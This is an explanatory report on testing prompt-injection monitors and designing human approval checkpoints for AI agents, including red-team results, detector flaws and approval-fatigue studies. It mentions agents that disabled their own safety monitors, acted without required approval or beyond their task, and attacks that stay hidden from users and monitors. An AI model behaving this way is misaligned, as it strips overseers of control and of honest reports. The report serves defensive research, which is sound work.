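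The choice of model can hide all these differences. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would appear to work. A low attack success rate is evidence for a monitor only if the rate without the monitor is much higher.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they left to outside text. In some requests, the user specifies everything, such as the new address when asking the agent to change one. In others, the user names the action but leaves the details to a document, such as a bill the agent is asked to pay. In the vaguest, the user leaves even the choice of action to outside text, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

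With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user's request was fully specified, 31% when it lacked details and 54% when it left the choice of action open. With ProtectAI, the rates were 4%, 19% and 46%. When a user leaves the agent to work out what to do from a document, planted text no longer has to look like an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions is more likely to miss it.

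The last group contains only four user tasks, and the 54% is 13 of 24 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the second benchmark, the pattern appeared in only two of the three task suites. Still, it agrees with Yang, Zhou and colleagues' finding that monitors on actions missed far less once the request stated its limits.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. For many of the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT limited the agent to reading, which stops the attack but can also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

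Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, try to reduce this loss for agents that work through a screen. Their system, SA-CUA, asks the user to clarify a vague task before starting it. The model that chooses actions then receives screenshots with every untrusted region masked. If the model needs a value from one of those regions, such as the name of a software package, the system accepts the value only if it matches an expectation formed without reading the untrusted text.

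On one benchmark, an agent protected by SA-CUA completed 86.2% of its tasks, and no attack against it succeeded. With a version of CaMeL adapted to screens, the figure was 18.5% of tasks. SA-CUA's protection assumes that the user's list of trusted sites and contacts is sound and that nobody has broken into any of them. Even so, the result suggests that system-level security doesn't have to reduce an agent's usefulness as much as CaMeL does.

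### A near-perfect score for the wrong reason

A test can also mislead when the attacker doesn't adapt, because attacked and clean examples may differ in ways unrelated to malice. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined a detector that reads a model's hidden state, the internal numbers the model computes before producing any output. In principle, such a detector could stop an injection before the agent acts. The model operated websites from screenshots, and the researchers placed banners with malicious instructions on some of them.

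The detector's AUC was 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, font, colour and position. The detector's AUC for separating gibberish banners from clean screens was also 0.998, but its AUC for separating malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

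The detector had apparently learned to respond more to the banners' appearance than to their meaning. In use, it might flag harmless banners in a similar style and miss attacks that look different. The meaning may still have mattered somewhat, because the detector did better (0.718) at separating malicious banners from harmless commands. The study had only 20 test sessions and five harmless commands, which is too few to establish whether it did.

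The test was flawed for attacks placed in a page's text or a tool's output. The researchers made each attacked example by adding text to a clean one, so the attacked examples were always longer. A simple formula using four numbers, including the added length, separated the two groups perfectly, while the detector scored only 0.705 and 0.771. The formula would be useless in a real deployment, where there is no clean copy for comparison, but its perfect score shows that a detector could pass such a test without recognising malicious content.

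Li and colleagues studied one fairly small model on one benchmark, and other detectors may do better. To find out whether they do, a tester needs harmless examples that match the attacks in length and appearance.

### Two outside tests of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the first, a two-week pilot. Its staff inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, and also used existing monitoring benchmarks and a more dynamic form of attack (Apollo Research, *Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026).

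Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommended repairs. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on held-out attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

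The held-out result is the better evidence, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied. It suggests that the repairs work against new attacks from the same team. However, the companies describe only one round of repair and retesting, so the result doesn't show how the stronger classifier would do against attackers who had time to study it. Neither company says how many attacks there were, who paid for the pilot or whether false alarms increased. The missing information on false alarms matters most, since any monitor can lower its miss rate by blocking more. Anthropic also cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

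Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

| Models | Success without a monitor | Success with the product's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (Claude Code's auto mode) |
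| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Codex's Auto-review) |

The result is much better evidence that the Claude models resist attacks than that auto mode stops them. If each of the three models had 720 runs without a monitor, a rate of 0.09% represents about two successful attacks in 2,160 runs. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop. Many more attacks would have succeeded without auto-review, which prevented about seven in ten of them.

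Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. This makes the comparison between the tested models fairer, because none of them faced attacks tuned to it. But the test gives little evidence about an attacker who practises on Opus 5 with auto mode switched on.

Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. The gap between the companies may therefore be different in ordinary use, especially as the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. The test used the versions available on July 17, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

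### What zero successes can show

As with Opus 5's clean result in the browser tests, the true success rate could be above zero even though the runs produced no successes. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 720 independent runs, the limit is about 0.4%.

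But the ten runs of a scenario share the same task and planted text. If the attack in each scenario either always succeeds or always fails, ten runs give no more information than one. The test then has only 72 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. The appropriate limit is probably between 0.4% and 4%, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run but runs of the same scenario still have a lot in common. For an agent that reads 1,000 such texts a year, 0.4% would mean about 4 successful attacks and 4% would mean about 40.

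The same problem affects the comparison with Codex. A rate of 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 runs. If nearly all of them came from four scenarios that worked almost every time, the difference between four scenarios and none could be due to chance. If they were spread over 20 scenarios, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would show which case is closer to the truth.

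Both upper limits apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. On August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a different attack. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the set-up. Willison (2026) endorses Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

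### What a convincing test report contains

A test report should show how strong the attacker was by giving the number of attempts, the feedback after each one and the attacker's knowledge of the monitor. Attackers should adapt their attacks to the version that customers will use, and some attacks should stay hidden from the monitor's developer. Nasr and colleagues recommend using people as well as automated methods, and giving those people details of every defence in the system. Even then, a good result shows at most that a serious attempt to break the monitor failed.

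The report should also give the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary tasks completed, and results for the same agent with the monitor switched off. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether the monitor stopped the attacks, the model resisted them, or the agent became too restricted to do anything. The false alarm rate is more informative if the test includes harmless examples that resemble the attacks. Separate results for precise and vague requests would help a company whose staff tend to write short instructions.

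Evaluators should report successes for each scenario, and the margin of error should reflect the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs. Li and colleagues similarly resample whole sessions, because the steps within one session aren't independent.

Testers must also report what they counted as a catch. Apollo Research points out that a monitor can step in when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. If a monitor lets an agent write a harmful script but stops the agent from running it, one tester might count a miss and another a catch, so their miss rates may not be comparable. If a language model does the counting, a person should check a sample, because Nasr and colleagues found that automatic graders can be unreliable and open to manipulation.

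Tests should also target the monitor itself, because an attacker's text can influence a monitor that reads it. The test report should state what the monitor reads and how it performed when that material was hostile. The agent may also interfere with the monitor. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI agents switched off or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work that October. Testers should therefore confirm that the monitor ran throughout and that the agent had no permission to change the monitor's settings.

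Finally, the test report should name who paid, who chose the attacks, which safeguards were missing and which versions of the model and monitor were tested. An outside test that the developer pays for can be informative if the tester keeps the attacks secret and publishes the failures. But the results become less useful once the model or the monitor changes. Apollo expects to repeat its campaigns when developers release new monitors or models become riskier. A buyer can reasonably ask for the date of the last test and a list of what has changed since.

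## Deciding which actions wait for a person and what that person sees

Even a well-tested monitor misses some attacks, so operators often make the most dangerous actions wait for a person, who can look into claims that software can't check. In the support ticket example, approval helps only if the agent stops before sending the customer's history and the employee can see from the approval request that something is wrong.

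### Kinds of checkpoint

The most familiar approach is to ask the user about each action just before it runs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that four did this at least some of the time. Under this approach, the planted paragraph can get the account history sent only if an employee sees the email and approves it. But it can still make the agent use any tool that needs no approval, which often includes reading files, and it can distort what the agent tells the employee. The settings can also be misleading. With a permission in the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it replied that the user's prompt had implied permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to prevent this except by removing the agent's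 access to the tool.

Approving a plan takes fewer decisions. The user reads what the agent intends to do and corrects it before the agent carries it out. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and then studied discussions on Reddit, where they found developers concentrating their effort on planning. Reviewing the plan works well against misunderstandings, which are often visible in it. But an injected instruction may arrive only after the user has approved the plan, when the agent opens the ticket. The approval then gives protection only if something holds the agent to the plan. Even when the plan is enforced, a step such as "reply to the customer" can leave room for planted text to change what the reply contains or where it goes.

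In many products, the user also decides only once whether to trust a folder or tool. The user may have given that trust weeks before the attacker's text arrived, and a compromised agent can then misuse everything it covers. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, with no attacker involved. Withdrawing trust can also be difficult. Michael and Roesner could not revoke Cowork's access to a folder from within the product, and old sessions kept their permissions when reopened. Rashidi traces several weaknesses in coding agents to checking permission once and never checking it again. PORTICO, a system in that review, instead grants a permission for a single subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends.

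Users can also write rules in advance that always allow a kind of action, always forbid it or ask each time. An agent following an injected instruction can take any action under an "allow" rule but needs a person's approval under an "ask" rule. A "never" rule blocks the action, provided the software recognises it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a language model that sorted tools into categories, such as deleting and spending, from their names and descriptions. Simulated "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, so the rules might miss more tools if an attacker wrote the descriptions.

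The loosest arrangement lets the agent work while the user watches and can interrupt. An injected instruction can succeed if it takes effect before the user reacts, and sending a file takes a single tool call. Sometimes the user has no other control. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. The agent opened Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT otherwise required.

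### Which actions should stop

Making an agent wait for approval adds little if someone can easily undo the action. A developer can review an edit to a file under version control an hour later and reverse it. Approval matters more before an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request state whether the user can reverse the action, and how, because one deletion can be much riskier than another. Operators can also make more actions reversible, for example by giving the agent a copy of the folder, so that fewer actions have to wait.

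Actions that reach other people should wait for human approval, even if they look minor. Nobody can take back an email once someone has read it, and an attacker needs an action like this to get stolen data out.

Developers' habits fit this poorly. Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Reading doesn't damage a file, but an agent has to read data before it can leak it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The highest share, 36%, often did so for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, and the lowest, 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files. The actions that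 could carry stolen data out therefore got the least scrutiny. A better policy would require approval for sending anything to a new destination once the agent has read both private data and a stranger's text.

The user must also be able to judge the action. An office worker asked to approve an unfamiliar shell command can't tell whether it is safe. The operator should block such actions or refer them to someone who understands them, such as an administrator. Asking the user is also pointless when the organisation has already decided. If company policy forbids sending account histories to outside addresses, the support employee shouldn't be able to approve sending one.

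### What the request should show

Suppose the support agent stops for approval before sending the account history. A useful approval request shows the exact action, its target and its effect: the full message and its attachment, the recipient's address with a warning that it is new, and a note that nobody can recall the message once it is sent. "Allow the agent to use email?" leaves out almost all of this. The employee's original request should appear beside these details, because asking for a summary would not normally lead to an outgoing email.

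Software outside the model should take the details shown to the person from the tool call itself, because the agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's claims. Auto mode hides such explanations from its classifier for the same reason.

The most important detail in an approval request has to come first, because many people won't read the rest. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked mainly at one part, such as the named file (32%) or the command or title (25%). Adding the agent's reasoning probably wouldn't help much, since 42% sometimes skipped it when they were short of time, tired or faced with a lot of text.

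A preview of the change may work better. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which compare a file line by line before and after a change, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey can't show that the diffs caused the extra care, but a diff does give an approver something specific to check. Being careful with code in general made little difference. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

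Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve requests carelessly. Among them, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so people may read requests carefully less often than they say.

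It should also be clear what a user's refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, because an agent that is refused only one action may look for another way to reach the same goal.

### When the approved action differs from what runs

A person approves an action based on how things stand when the request appears. By the time the action runs, a file or web page may have changed, or a supplier may have altered a tool. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Even if nothing changes, the request may leave out important information, as with the identical build commands described earlier, one of which deleted a project's source code.

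Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks on which a combination of rewritten prompts, checks for changed data and merged tool calls cut the rate of flaws caused by data changing between an agent's check and its action from 12% to 8%, leaving two-thirds of them. Another study in the review found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's decision and its click. One of the now-patched flaws in how Claude Code loaded projects could leak the user's Anthropic API keys before the user had answered whether to trust the project.

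The remedy is to check again immediately before the action runs. An approval should apply to one exact tool call, with all its options, and to the current contents of any script it will start. The software can store a hash of each script, a short code that changes if the script does, and ask the user again if the hash no longer matches. The software can't stop a web page from changing, but the approval can still fix the values that matter. A user who agrees to pay a named hotel up to £120 is protected if the page later shows a different recipient or a higher price.

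### When the agent's summary leaves out the harm

Many people review an agent's work only when it has finished. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52% said they check the result at the end. Reviewing only at the end is a weak defence against injection, because a compromised agent can carry out the attacker's action and then give the user an ordinary answer to the original request.

In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often this happens. They split the attack success rate into a covert rate, for attacks that leave no sign in the agent's final reply, and an overt rate, for attacks that the reply reveals. In August 2026 they reported results for four older models on the AgentDojo benchmark, testing each on 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The table gives the rates, without any defence, for an attack they designed to stay hidden.

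| Model | All successful attacks | Covert successes | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

Attacks can hide their harm from users without being designed to. With the existing attack that did this best, between 50% and 83% of successes were covert, depending on the model. An attack's total success rate is a poor guide to whether users will notice it. Another attack on the Llama model succeeded 32.1% of the time, almost as often as the one in the table, but its covert rate was only 2.6%.

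A monitor called Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, cut the designed attack's total success rate to between 4% and 20%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 74% to 96% were covert, a higher share on every model than without the monitor. A user reading the final reply would therefore catch few of the attacks the monitor missed, so the two checks don't fail independently.

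Newer models resist injection much better, and the share of covert successes may differ for them too. Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each reply revealed the attack, though they compared its judgements with another model's and with people's. They tested only single requests, and in a longer conversation the user might discover the attack later.

A record made by the software that runs the tool calls is more reliable than the agent's summary. It can list every message sent, file changed and site contacted, even if the agent omits or misreports them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of this kind, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited agents' actions. A record can't undo sending an email, so messages to outsiders still need a person's approval before they go out.

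### How well people catch problems

Lee and colleagues tested attacks but not people's reactions to them. The main experiments on people instead covered ordinary coding errors, manipulative web pages and actions that an agent took without being asked. None of them measured how often people miss an injected action.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and had a silent defect that none of the provided tests caught in the other two. The programmers knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

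In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required tests, but often the extra check couldn't have exposed the fault. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases a targeted check produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the programmer misread it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

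The overall rate depends heavily on the defects chosen, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A strange recipient on an email may be easier to spot than a fault in a program. But the programmers spent several minutes on each task, far longer than most people spend on an approval request.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied human oversight of an agent on web pages built to manipulate visitors, for instance with a box already ticked to share personal data. The pages contained no instructions aimed at the agent. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing eight others. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Oversight increased avoidance of the manipulation on 10 of the 16 kinds of page, made no difference on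 four and reduced it on two. Each of these results comes from only about a dozen people.

In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator stopped to ask the user on five kinds of page. The people overseeing it did worst on those same five, avoiding the manipulation 25% to 82% of the time, compared with at least 90% on the other kinds. Stopping at a sensible moment evidently isn't enough if the person doesn't recognise the problem. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab the agent chose and missed the rest. Many of the successes came from people ending a task out of caution because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

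Yan's experiment compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model let routine actions through and asked about ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

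| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Every private-information action in the simulated day was unrequested, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing participants had requested, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it. They couldn't have known this in advance, but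 an operator can often know it if they know which tasks the agent will do.

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than approval of every action (95% interval 8 to 32). The gap from automatic review was about 14 points, but it was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people solely for the rules group. These late recruits don't explain the gap from approval of every action, which was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 eligible participants from the initial random assignment, though only 16 of them had written rules.

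Participants may have approved actions more readily because nothing real was at stake, and some unrequested actions were probably welcome. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But participants also let the agent read private messages and post publicly that they were travelling, and they felt about equally in control in all three groups.

### A developer and an office worker

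Suppose a developer uses an agent to fix bugs that the public reports, and an office worker uses one to enter suppliers' invoices in a spreadsheet and prepare payments. Both agents read text from strangers. Of the two users, only the developer understands shell commands.

| Action | Developer | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the working folder | Runs; the developer checks the diff before sharing the code | Runs on a copy; the worker checks a preview of the spreadsheet |
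| Run a command inside the sandbox | Runs | Runs |
| Run a command outside the sandbox | Waits; shows the full command and any script it starts | Software blocks it |
| Install a new package | Waits; shows its name and source | An administrator decides |
| Connect to a new site | Waits, or an administrator decides if the agent can reach important credentials | An administrator decides |
| Email a new recipient | Waits; shows the address, text and attachments | Waits; shows the address, text and attachments |
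| Pay a supplier | Software blocks it | Waits; shows the amount, the account and any change of account |
| Delete a file permanently | Waits; shows whether a backup exists | Software blocks it and offers a recoverable bin |
| Read stored passwords or keys | Software blocks it | Software blocks it |

Each team will need to adjust these starting points to its own work. The office worker gets fewer requests about technical matters because their approval would add no protection. This makes the agent less flexible, and someone has to answer the requests that go to the administrator.

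Suppose an agent is working on a request to fix a spelling mistake on a web page, and the bug report contains planted text telling it to install a package the project has never used. A developer who sees the package next to the request has good reason to refuse. If the bug did require a new package, the decision would be harder, and the developer would have to check where the package came from.

An invoice might instead contain a false statement that the supplier has changed banks. The payment request shows the new account beside the old one, and the office worker is well placed to judge the change. They can check it by calling the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

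## Deciding how often to ask: checkpoints against fatigue

Each approval request lets a person stop a dangerous action, but it also uses some of the attention they need for the next request. An office worker who approves two supplier payments a day can check each account number. If the agent also asked before opening every file, the worker would soon approve requests without checking them, and might approve a payment to a changed account. Anyone setting up checkpoints therefore has to choose an escalation rate, the share of the agent's actions that go to a person.

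### Warnings, permissions and alarms

Approval fatigue predates AI agents. Through habituation, people respond less to a signal the more often it appears without consequences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites earlier work in which users clicked through more than 90% of browser warnings about a website's security certificate without reading them. This rate can vary, because the design of a warning also affects how people respond, as Salerno and colleagues note in their review of such research. Their review also cites studies in which Android users paid little attention to apps' permission requests and often misunderstood them.

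Hospitals and security teams have a similar problem with alarms, and heavy workloads can affect experts too. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the typical load was 50. This single case can't prove that fatigue caused the error.

Better evidence comes from people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers' backlogs were growing.

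The agents may have written better code by the end, and an approval needs fewer comments than a rejection. But approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

### How Claude Code users answer

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic concluded that many people were approving by reflex.

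The approval rate can't show this on its own. If 5 in 10,000 requests were dangerous, a careful person who refused only those would approve 99.95%. Users who refuse 3% refuse far more requests than that, presumably because many harmless actions are also unwanted. The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous too, since newer models may have proposed fewer unwanted actions.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of closer scrutiny, which probably explains some of it. But a user may also reject a whole plan because they dislike one of its many choices. If a plan had 16 independent choices and the user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. People clearly engage with plans, but the figures don't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans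 than in single actions.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

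*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some cases belong to both groups. The reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

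### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

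The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed only six that the testers had blocked. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study may understate how careful people are in real work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may overstate their care, but the stakes probably make some difference.

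The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. If so, some of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, which makes the classifier's score harder to interpret. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials would be good evidence of how people react to those commands but weak evidence of how the classifier handles others. The article gives no false alarm rate for the study either, although the earlier rate of 0.4% on employees' work suggests that the classifier wasn't just blocking everything.

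Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent, paid for the study and published it to support a change to the product. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so the change makes the product more attractive whether or not it makes it safer. An independent team should repeat the study with developers working on their own projects. Still, the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. If real developers caught such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only about 54% of them.

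### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied users' real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

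At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The main difficulty is that users chose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe harm simply because they involve more dangerous work. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions and more chances to do damage.

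The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the harmful share would be lower in auto mode even with both modes equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any human check of the model's grades. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that manual approval, as people practise it, is much safer than auto mode, but it is weak evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

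### A model of a tiring reviewer

If requests wear people out, there may be a point at which asking more often lets more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests they have handled:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and ℓ is the number of requests so far. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. The slope is how much r falls with each further request, and r_min is the lowest value r can reach.

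With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. At the 35th request, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 10, or 0.8. It falls to 0.5 at the 50th request and reaches the floor at the 65th. From then on, the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many difficult cases, and labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired.

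When 64% of the actions went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35 of 83) got through, compared with 57% (about 47) when every action did. The reviewer judges about 60 actions with reliability at its floor when everything is escalated, but only about 15 of the 80 escalated at the lower rate. This improvement in reliability more than makes up for the dangerous actions that run without review.

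| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation, and their shape depends on its assumption that reviewers become less reliable as requests accumulate. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that would fit the curve to real people. The result also depends on reasonably good risk scores. If the system chose which actions to escalate at random, asking more often would still catch more dangerous actions, because even an exhausted reviewer in the simulation stops one in five.

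The exact rate of 64% doesn't predict what a real team would see, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and one person decided which ones counted as dangerous. When nearly every action is harmless, a good filter could remove a much larger share of the approval requests.

### Why fewer requests are not enough

In the model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Turan acknowledges is unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Turan builds on, use curves that start lower, including one where a person starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and eventually declines to 50%. But the testers in Anthropic's study did far worse than even that 50%, missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

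Asking less often can't make approvals reliable by itself. Suppose a person catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Over 125 requests, with dangerous actions spread evenly, they would catch about 10%. Even if asking less often kept them at their early rate all day, they would catch only 17%, and about five out of six dangerous actions would still get through.

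Some people do much better, which suggests the kind of request matters. The participants whom Yan asked about every action blocked more than half of the actions that went beyond their tasks. They had nothing else to do, read plain descriptions of each action's effects, and saw enough out-of-bounds actions to have good reason to expect more. A developer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones has little reason to expect it.

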